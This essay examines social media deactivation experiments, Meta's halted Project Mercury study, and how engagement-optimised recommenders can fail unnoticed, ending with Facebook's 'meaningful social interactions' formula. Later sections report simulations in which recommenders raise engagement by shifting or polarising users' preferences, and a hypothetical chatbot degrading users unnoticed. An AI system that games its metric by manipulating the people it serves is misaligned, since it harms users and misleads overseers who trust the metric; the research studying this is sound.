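Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends, knew less about the news, and became less politically polarised. After the payments stopped, they used Facebook much less than before. They also placed a lower monetary value on it, so the payment people ask for to give up a platform may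 overstate its worth to them.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, while the earlier study had about 1,600 people. All were adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. The comparison therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away. Meta's researchers took part, but the company could not block publication.

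After the election, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. An index of the three answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and 0.041 for people who left Instagram. If the index follows a bell curve, leaving Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th, and leaving Instagram would move them to the 51.6th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

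Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with other differences in emotional state, though not all the figures come from the same questionnaire.

| Comparison | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Leaving Instagram for five more weeks | 0.04 |
| Leaving Facebook for five more weeks | 0.06 |
| College graduates compared with others | 0.09 |
| Average psychological intervention, such as therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 |
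| Worsening among Americans aged 18 to 24, 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 |
| Republicans compared with Democrats | 0.48 |

Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing about a fifth as much as a typical psychological intervention does. That would be hard for one person to notice, but if the average held across 100 million users, the total gain would be equivalent to nearly four million people moving one step up the happiness scale.

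The people who left mostly switched to other apps rather than spending the time offline. Phone tracking of some participants showed that leaving Facebook freed up 37 minutes a day, about three-quarters of which went to other apps. Leaving Instagram freed up 20 minutes a day, all of which went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with their competitors.

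Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, which excluded anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to leave the platform. That rule presumably removed some of the people who got the most out of the platform and some who found it hardest to stop, so it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the effect on a typical user.

### How much use people would rather avoid

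People can use an app more than they want to without feeling much worse for it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment designed to measure this unwanted use. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers looked for two components of addiction. One is habit, where using an app today makes a person use it more later. The other is a lack of self-control, where a person uses the app more than they had planned to.

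To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group. To measure self-control, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with changes taking effect the next day. Using it was optional and unpaid, yet 89% set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would have paid an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

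Allcott and colleagues use these results in a model of people's choices and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the reduction the limits produced. One likely reason for the gap is that people underestimated how much they would use their phones, so they may have asked for less help than they needed. The estimate ranges from under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to over 100 minutes for 13%.

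These figures have some weaknesses. The researchers guided people through setting limits, which probably made the tool more effective than it would be if an app simply offered it. The experiment also took place during the pandemic, before short videos became dominant. But adjusting the sample to match the American population raised the estimate.

The effects on wellbeing were again small. The paid group's wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people concentrated better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not clearly change. The group with limits improved by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

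The researchers estimate that overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about $80 a year, which comes to $20.3 billion a year for all American users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of consumer surplus a year. By these figures, people can overuse an app and still benefit from it overall.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

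Estimates of consumer surplus usually hold everyone else's use fixed, so they miss cases like the friends in the earlier example, who would be better off if they all left. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call a product a trap if people use it but wish it didn't exist.

They tested for it in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then said how much they would need if the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave for money. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students, including themselves, off the platform. The researchers promised to carry out this mass deactivation if two-thirds of the students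 at a university signed up.

| Four weeks off the platform | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when others have offers to leave too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone leaving | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid something for everyone to leave. The average TikTok user valued leaving alone at $55 less than staying, and everyone leaving at $24 more than staying. Being off TikTok while others still used it was therefore $79 worse than nobody using it. Ordinary deactivation experiments take people off a platform that others still use, so they may understate how much better off people would be if everyone left.

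*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief, reports that non-users were even keener than users to get rid of the platforms. About 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would have paid for everyone to leave it. Among users who wished the platform could be switched off for everyone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. As a check, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, and students placed a high positive value on everyone having them. The result is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of the method or a general dislike of phones.

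Each student is choosing sensibly given what the others do, so the trap doesn't require anyone to lack self-control. The trap also gives a company a reason to make life worse for people who don't use its product, because users then lose more by leaving.

The exact numbers are uncertain. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and they put the chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen at about 45%. Students were also asked a simpler question, whether they would prefer a world without the platform, and their answers differed from the money values. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, perhaps because a month off together is more appealing than losing the app for good. Among Instagram users, 57% said yes, more than the share who would have paid.

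### Project Mercury

Meta had also studied what happens when people leave, in an internal project called Mercury. Parts of it became public in November 2025 in a brief by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025), Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 and found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

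The brief alleges that Meta then called off further work and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done. The brief also alleges that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

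Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He said that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after quitting, and that this was no evidence of Facebook's actual effect (Newsio, *Meta halted internal research suggesting social media harm, court filing alleges*, 2025).

Stone has a point, because people know whether they have quit Facebook, whereas a placebo keeps patients in a drug trial from knowing whether they got the drug. If people have read that Facebook makes users miserable, they may expect to feel better without it and answer accordingly. A week is also very short. Someone may enjoy a break only while it is new, or miss the app at first and benefit later. Newsio reports that the full design involved a month away from Facebook and Instagram, and that the one-week result came from initial tests. The reports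 give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. Improvements in published one-week experiments range from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.47, each in a study of about 150 people, so we learn little from the direction of the effect alone.

But Stone's explanation doesn't rule out real harm. People whom Facebook makes unhappy may well have noticed, in which case those who believed it was bad for them would benefit most from leaving. The pilot study's flaws were a reason to run a better one, and Meta's researchers were helping to do that in the autumn of 2020, in the large deactivation experiment published in 2025. Its control group also quit for a week, which should have reduced the influence of expectations because everyone was in a study about leaving. This experiment found an improvement too, but a small one.

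*Mountains of Evidence*, an article in the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, calls one Meta experiment the most incriminating of 31 internal studies because the company's researchers concluded that social media harms mental health. If that experiment is Mercury, it is more useful as evidence about Meta than about mental health. Meta had begun to measure an effect that its engagement data doesn't capture, and according to the brief, it stopped when it disliked the results.

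### The dispute over small effects

Sceptics argue that if social media were the main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health since about 2012, people who quit would improve much more than they do. Early, small experiments found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations, and a later one with a much larger sample found roughly half that. A 2023 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

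Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, correctly objects that the Instagram effect is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the number of outcomes tested. If Instagram had no effect, a single test would produce a result this strong 1.6% of the time. But the researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, so about one would look this strong by chance. The Facebook effect remains significant after the correction.

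Expectations are harder to correct for. The average effect is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving one step on a five-step scale, so about one person in 26 giving a slightly more positive answer because they expected to feel better could produce all of it. The control group's week off makes this less likely but can't exclude it, because people who had stayed away for six weeks knew they had done so. About 80% of those who left Facebook in the 2020 study agreed that leaving was good for them, according to a passage Newport quotes in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook*. They may have been reporting what they felt or what they had expected to feel.

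The main reply to the sceptics is that these experiments are weak evidence either way about the effects on a generation growing up with social media. Felton (2026) argues this in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, without taking a position on whether the effects are small. The experiments test adults who quit for a few weeks after years of use. A girl who learned at 13 to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so long after she deletes the app. Her friends also stay on the platform, so she may still see its content on their phones, pick up their distress or miss out on their plans. If social media has changed how teenagers as a group live, it may have affected even those who never joined.

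Felton recommends measuring such effects with experiments that assign whole groups, such as schools, to use social media less. These experiments may or may not find larger effects. He notes that the benefit of quitting could also fade as people get used to having quit, and that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too.

NYU Stern's *The Uncontrolled Experiment* explains that Haidt and his colleague Zachary Rausch separate the question of whether ordinary use is safe for an individual adolescent from the question of whether social media caused the rise in mental illness in the early 2010s. They answer yes to the second, which is harder to establish because a product can harm many people without causing a national trend.

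A small average can also hide serious harm. An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone who left felt very slightly better, or that 6% of them improved by one standard deviation and nobody else changed. It could also mean that a fifth improved by half a standard deviation while the rest felt worse by 0.05, because they missed something they enjoyed.

In the large deactivation experiment, women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.11 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group by age and sex. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. But the result fits a concern raised before the study, so it is more credible than a pattern nobody had predicted. Among people who left Facebook, those over 35 benefited more. The 2020 study found larger gains among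 people who were unhappier to begin with, but the later experiment found no clear difference.

The self-control and collective-trap experiments also tested only adults. The lawsuits mostly concern children, who may find it harder to stop and whose friendships may depend more on being online. No one has run a comparable experiment in which thousands of 14-year-olds leave Instagram, so both the sceptics and their critics have to extrapolate from adults.

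### What quitting can show about the recommender

A person who deactivates Instagram loses her friends' photos, her likes and notifications, the adverts and the endless scroll, along with the ranking. Let $W$ stand for average wellbeing when people are off a platform, when they use it with engagement ranking, and when they use it with some alternative ranking. Then

$$W_{\text{off}}-W_{\text{eng}}=(W_{\text{off}}-W_{\text{alt}})+(W_{\text{alt}}-W_{\text{eng}})$$

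Deactivation experiments measure how much quitting a platform improves wellbeing, which is about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook. They don't isolate the effect of changing the ranking. A better algorithm might not improve wellbeing at all, or it might improve it by the same 0.06, which would give people the whole benefit of quitting while they kept the app. The gain could even be larger than 0.06 if people would be better off on a well-ranked Facebook than off it.

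The ranking experiments directly estimate how much ranking affects wellbeing. Neither the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which changed only a small part of people's use, nor the experiment that switched X users between feeds detected an effect. These results suggest that ranking has a small effect, but only for the few alternative rankings that researchers have tested and the adults who used them.

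A social network can also do harm without a recommender. Allcott and colleagues cite research which found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed then, so engagement ranking can't have been the cause. The students who used Instagram for fear of missing out would probably have felt the same if its feed had been chronological, because their friends would still have been using it.

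On the other hand, deactivation experiments could miss harm that is common to all engagement-ranked feeds. If someone leaves Instagram and spends the time on TikTok instead, and both feeds are equally bad for her, the experiment will show no effect.

According to ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research after it found 'evidence'* (2025), the school districts' brief makes a more specific allegation about ranking, that Meta optimised for teenagers' engagement despite recognising that this showed them more harmful content. Meta disputes the allegations, and the documents behind them were not public when the article appeared. The allegation concerns what teenagers saw, so even if it is true, it doesn't establish how much the content affected them.

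The recommender could also do harm by keeping people on the app longer than they want. In June 2026, three months after the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, Allcott and colleagues wrote that such liability could give platforms a stronger incentive to consider the harm their designs cause. But they warned that courts and regulators need to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones, which also raise time spent. They define an addictive feature as one that users would choose in advance not to have. It makes users want to restrict their future use, while an engaging feature makes them want to allow themselves more.

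A platform could apply this definition to its ranking by combining an A/B test with the limit-setting tool. If people with the new ranking spent more time on the app but set tighter limits for the following day than people with the old one, they would probably rather not have spent the extra time. If they set looser limits, the new ranking would probably be giving them something they wanted.

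## Whether high performance would reveal a failure

It took a large deactivation experiment to find the small effect of Facebook and Instagram on wellbeing. The platforms' everyday figures would not have revealed it, even if the recommenders had been better at maximising engagement.

### Two feeds with the same results

A recommender learns only from how well it does on its measured goal. Suppose people spend 40 minutes a day on a platform, which then tests two new feeds on separate groups of users. Feed A shows more posts from close friends, and some users then arrange to meet those friends. Feed B shows more frightening health stories, and users keep scrolling in the hope of reassurance. Both feeds raise use to 44 minutes a day and produce the same increases in likes, comments and return visits. But feed A improves wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations, while feed B lowers it by the same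 amount.

The two logs differ in which posts people saw, but neither records whether those posts did anyone any good. The company would be glad to launch either feed. If its engineers then improve the model until people stay for 48 minutes, they learn that the model has become better at keeping people, but not which kind of feed they have.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, makes the argument more precise:

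$$\frac{P(\text{helps}\mid\text{gain})}{P(\text{harms}\mid\text{gain})}=\frac{P(\text{helps})}{P(\text{harms})}\times\frac{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{helps})}{P(\text{gain}\mid\text{harms})}$$

If helpful and harmful changes are equally likely to produce the gain, the last fraction is one and the gain is no evidence of whether the change helped users. Defenders of engagement think the fraction is well above one, because people seldom spend more time on something that makes them worse off. If it is three, a change that began with even odds of being helpful ends up with odds of three to one. But the company can't calculate the fraction from the time users spend. Finding it requires measuring wellbeing across many changes, and it could fall as engineers use up the improvements that users would welcome.

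A malfunctioning recommender is much easier to notice than one that successfully pursues a bad goal. If a fault fills people's feeds with posts in a language they can't read, the measured time on the platform drops within hours and engineers undo the change. When a recommender is good at pursuing a bad goal, that measurement rises, so the company has no reason to investigate.

### A bug that raised revenue

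Even a system that does its job badly can look successful if its failures raise the metric. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted had to search again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads seemed more relevant next to bad results.

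Bing's executives used its share of all searches and its revenue as long-term goals, and by those measures the bug counted as an improvement that Microsoft should have released to all users. People could still recognise the failure by comparing a page of results with the query, but they can't check a feed this way because it has no query.

Kohavi and colleagues looked for a better metric by splitting up the number of queries:

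$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}}=\frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}}\times\frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}}\times\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't reveal anything. Queries per session are ambiguous, since more can mean that people are struggling and fewer can mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Bing made a key part of its criterion because "satisfied users will come more". The researchers acknowledge that Bing also assumes a better experience will bring in more users each month, which it can't test in such an experiment.

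Sessions per user is probably a better metric for search than for feeds. People usually return to a search engine because they have a new question, but they may return to a feed out of habit. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems*, a 2019 review, describes the Bing case as an extreme example of a misleading test and warns that short-term effects may also have distorted the results of studies it covers.

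### A sleep campaign that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines an attempt by one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a small bonus to the ranking scores of these clips for a random 10% of its users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

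Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign group, and total use rose by 2.18%. Only 18.5% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, late-night use rose by about 93% among people who received one because of the campaign.

A near doubling of late-night use from one short clip is hard to believe, but the checks are reassuring. Among people who never opened the app in those hours, the two groups used it equally. The campaign also had no effect on live-stream viewing, which the ranking change didn't apply to. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat each user's eight days as independent, but both increases would still be statistically significant even if every user behaved identically on all eight days.

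Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The campaign failed at its purpose, but it would have looked like an outstanding launch by the standards of ordinary ranking changes.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's responses to the reminders. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in celebrities, it rarely shows that person celebrity videos, so it gets little evidence that could correct the mistake. That evidence may also be too weak to trigger an update, which leaves the system in what the researchers call an "inaction zone". The campaign put a celebrity video into the feed anyway. When people responded to it, the recommender adjusted their feeds using information it would not otherwise have collected. The researchers call this "forced exploration".

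Their best evidence is how the feeds changed. Categories that celebrity fans already tended to see, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of recommendations, while farming, cars and books lost some. People also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. This second change wasn't largest in the categories related to celebrity content, which suggests that the clips didn't simply work as advertisements for that content.

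Other evidence fits less well. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos' share of recommendations was only 0.58% higher than in the control group, from a base of about 2%, while the share of games was 3.9% higher. The researchers expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences could be due to chance. Part of the result also has simpler explanations. Someone who gets used to staying up late may go on doing so for weeks, whatever the recommender has learned. And if people watch more games and fewer farming videos at 2 a.m. than at noon, staying up later would by itself change the mix of videos they watch.

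The study measured behaviour, not wellbeing, and Luo and colleagues say that the implications for users' welfare "remain an open question". People may have lost sleep, found more videos they liked, or both. The platform could tell that its campaign had missed its aim only because it logs late-night use. If the aim had been to make people feel better rested, the same data would not have shown whether the campaign worked.

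### Users who become easier to satisfy

Luo and colleagues believe the campaign uncovered tastes people already had. If it had created those tastes instead, the viewing data could look much the same.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The second, which they call "auto-induced distributional shift", can happen when some users leave or when those who stay develop new interests.

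A recommender that plans ahead can increase engagement by changing users' tastes, whereas one that optimises only for the next item gains no engagement by changing them, though it may do so by accident. Suppose someone likes pottery, but the platform has few good pottery videos, so each visit yields 0.6 units of engagement. The platform has plenty of celebrity gossip, which would yield 0.9 units per visit once the person had acquired a taste for it, but acquiring that taste takes three visits with no engagement. Over $n$ visits, pottery yields $0.6n$ and gossip yields $0.9(n-3)$, so gossip yields more after more than nine visits. A system that plans far enough ahead can therefore learn to cultivate the taste for gossip, even though nobody programmed it to change people.

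*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and the chosen item as $x_t$, and treats engagement as the product $u_t\cdot x_t$. A recommender that maximises the sum of these products gets full credit for satisfying a preference that it created. To measure this problem, Carroll and colleagues also score the same items against the person's initial preferences, $u_0$, and against the preferences the person would have developed with random recommendations, as a rough substitute for having no recommender.

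The test used simulated users who tend to adopt tastes that suit what they expect to see. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so they were easier to engage.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with all three scores in its goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

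Planning raised engagement by 31%, but the items it chose had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. A platform would see only the engagement figure. Adding the other two scores to the goal largely solved the problem but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but a platform would consider it large.

The researchers set up the simulation so that a planner would act on its incentive, and they warn that real settings may differ. Their alternative scores are also imperfect, because someone who learns to love jazz has moved away from their initial preferences and may be very glad of it.

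Such an incentive can also arise without planning. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users come back more often if the top article interests them. They compared ordinary training with a method that runs 20 models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The models trained with selection became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training when models were more than 60% accurate, and less change below that level.

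In this simulation, therefore, the side effect accompanied better performance. A company that keeps whichever ranking does best in A/B tests also selects among models, though over fewer rounds and with real people. The researchers tried moving models between groups of users so that no model would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A platform has no logs from such a world to compare with its own.

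In one simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own. The recommender learned to work out a user's politics first, then show mostly posts from the other side, and spend the second half of the session on posts from the user's own side, which the user now clicked on more often. It did not do this to centrists, because it could not polarise them.

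The strategy had little advantage in reward over a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source. A comparison by engagement would have shown almost no difference between them, although the strategy had systematically polarised its users and the rule had done so only by chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans emphasise how abstract this simulation is. They also built the polarising effect into it, so it shows that a learner can find and use such an effect but doesn't show that the effect exists on real platforms.

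In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) argue that most systems in use don't have this problem. They distinguish "strategic" learners, which change the world while they optimise, from "agnostic" ones, which learn from existing data and affect the world only after launch. They prove that learning from data is agnostic. In their example, Netflix's recommender simply learned what viewers liked, and binge viewing emerged later.

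Their distinction is a good reason not to describe every recommender as a manipulator. But it concerns how side effects arise, and an agnostic system can still have bad ones. It is also less reassuring when a platform repeatedly retrains its models on people's responses to earlier models. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn about systems that learn from data first and then keep learning from live users. They imagine a chatbot that makes people happier by making them less intelligent, and suggest that nobody might notice.

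### Evidence of changed preferences on real platforms

The evidence from real platforms is much weaker than the simulations might suggest. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of undesirable influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". In the later experiment on X, switching on the algorithmic feed changed some people's political opinions and whom they followed. This is good evidence that a feed can change users' views and choices, but it doesn't show that X gained from the change or that its algorithm had learned to cause it.

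Outsiders often study TikTok with bots, programs that imitate users and record what the app recommends. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) points out that the bots' behaviour is often unrealistic and less varied than that of real people. A more basic problem is that bots have no preferences, so they cannot show whether recommendations change users' preferences. Some researchers now use viewing histories that people request from the platform under European data protection law and then donate. These can show that someone's viewing changed over time, but people's tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

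A better test would copy the last stage of Google's advertising experiment, when both groups saw identical ads. A platform could give one group a recommender that plans ahead and another group one that doesn't, then after several months show both the same random selection of videos. If the two groups chose differently, the feeds had changed their tastes. The platform could also ask people at the start what they would like to watch more of, which would help show whether their tastes had changed in a direction they wanted.

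### When stronger optimisation turns harmful

If a gain in the measure says little about the goal, a company might still hope that further gains do no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when that hope is justified. They write the measure as

$$M=G+\xi$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between the two. Someone chooses the options with the highest $M$, for instance the top 1%. Whether a higher $M$ still goes with a higher $G$ among those options depends on how common very large discrepancies are.

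| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the discrepancy | The goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls |

Enormous values are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a bell curve. The second row shows what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless. The last row shows the strong form, in which further optimisation is harmful.

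The harm arises because, under a power law, the higher the minimum discrepancy required, the further the average discrepancy exceeds that minimum. Suppose only options with a measured score of at least 11 get through. An option with a true value of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 10, and a worthless option needs at least 11. With the researchers' illustrative exponent of 3.5, the valuable options that get through score 17.7 on average and the worthless ones score 18.3. Picking the highest scorers therefore slightly favours the worthless options.

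As selection gets stricter in that case, the average value of the goal falls back to what a random choice would have given, but no lower. The outcome can be worse than random only if the discrepancy depends on the goal. If the most harmful options also have the largest discrepancies, as the most compulsive videos might, the loss can be unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes has a similar conclusion, but it relies on competition for a shared resource.

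The result also allows for cases where optimisation works well. If exceptional value is more common than exceptional error, the measure is an excellent guide to value among the highest-scoring options. A platform can't tell from the measured scores alone which of the two is more common among the feeds and videos it chooses from.

When the discrepancies between a measure and a goal follow a power law and the goal is bounded, strict selection is safe only if the two correlate almost perfectly. By the researchers' rough rule, a correlation of 0.9 justifies narrowing the options to about the top half, but no further. Safely choosing the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

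El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender for a user whose taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the true goal was 0.8, which most companies would be pleased with. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while the best version on that goal scored 56,539.

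The size of that gap depends heavily on the scoring rule. A recommendation that matches the user's current taste exactly earns 100,000 points, while one that misses by 0.1 earns about 100, so a few near-perfect matches can determine the total. The researchers say the example is not compelling evidence about practice. Still, it gives a company reason to be careful even if its metric once correlated well with user surveys. The correlation may hold for ordinary versions of the feed and fail for the version that scores highest on the metric, so the company would also have to survey users of that version.

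### What a survey could detect

Such surveys are well within a large platform's means. By the usual sample-size rule, detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes

$$n\approx\frac{16}{0.03^2}\approx 18{,}000$$

surveyed users per group. If only 1% of the people invited respond, the company has to invite 1.8 million people per group, far fewer than Kuaishou used to test one correction to its watch-time model. A survey of this size would probably tell the company whether it had feed A or feed B, which no amount of data on minutes could do. So companies have the ability to measure the difference, and what is missing is the measurement.

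An effect of 0.03 would be large for a single change to the ranking, since it is half the effect of leaving Facebook for five more weeks. A holdback is therefore a better place for the wellbeing survey. If the holdback were the size of Netflix's, with two equal groups and a 1% response rate, the survey could detect an effect of about 0.02.

Surveying users about a ranking also avoids the weakness that Meta's spokesman saw in Project Mercury. People usually don't know which version of a feed they have, so their expectations should affect both groups equally.

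Low response rates are a more serious difficulty. If feed B makes some people so unhappy that they delete the app, a survey inside the app will miss them, and the remaining users may look happier than before. The company would have to contact everyone it originally assigned to each group, including those who had left, and check whether respondents were similar in both groups. This costs more than a prompt between two videos, but medical researchers routinely do the same with patients who drop out of a trial.

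## Whether a better goal can be written down

A company that learns from such a survey that its feed does harm still has to give the recommender something else to maximise. The new goal will also be a number that software can compute, so it too may fail to track the feed's effects on users.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the goal it gave its product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for wellbeing than contact with other people, and said he expected time on the site to fall. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) said the News Feed would favour posts that start conversations, such as a friend's request for advice, and would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

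Besides its moral reason for making the new goal work, Facebook had a less public commercial one. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that, according to internal documents, comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

Facebook staff had little more than a month to turn "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, into a formula. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they did it. They asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments, in which some posts were given extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. In the resulting scale, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned 5, and a comment of about five words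 or more earned 30. Facebook multiplied the points by 0.5 if the person giving the feedback and the person receiving it were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Many of the people surveyed put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a plain reshare counted five times as much as a like. The experiments measured what makes people post more, which Facebook wanted for its own reasons. So the weights mixed what users found meaningful with what kept the site busy from the beginning.

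Suppose a holiday photo gets 40 likes from friends, whose interactions count in full, and so earns 40 points. A post about immigration that gets five long comments from strangers earns 5 × 30 × 0.3 = 45 points, because each long comment is worth 30 points and strangers' interactions are multiplied by 0.3. The score is the same whether the strangers are comforting the author or insulting each other.

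### What Facebook's researchers found

In tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a 2019 research note reporting that time spent looking at the feed rose.

Wellbeing was the stated aim, and Facebook measured it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people in 2018 that found no difference in general wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. By the usual sample-size rule, a survey that large could detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations with equal groups, or 0.03 if only a tenth of the respondents had the old ranking, so any benefit was probably small. In another test, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level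 of satisfaction by 0.5%.

Publishers were adapting to the change in Facebook's algorithm. In the autumn of 2018, the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading best. One of his company's lists, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. He had a reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both at BuzzFeed and much more widely. Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative, though the party had reason to blame the algorithm for its tone.

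The wellbeing survey would have missed most of this. If publishers write angrier posts, people with the old ranking see them too, so comparing the two groups leaves out the harm common to both.

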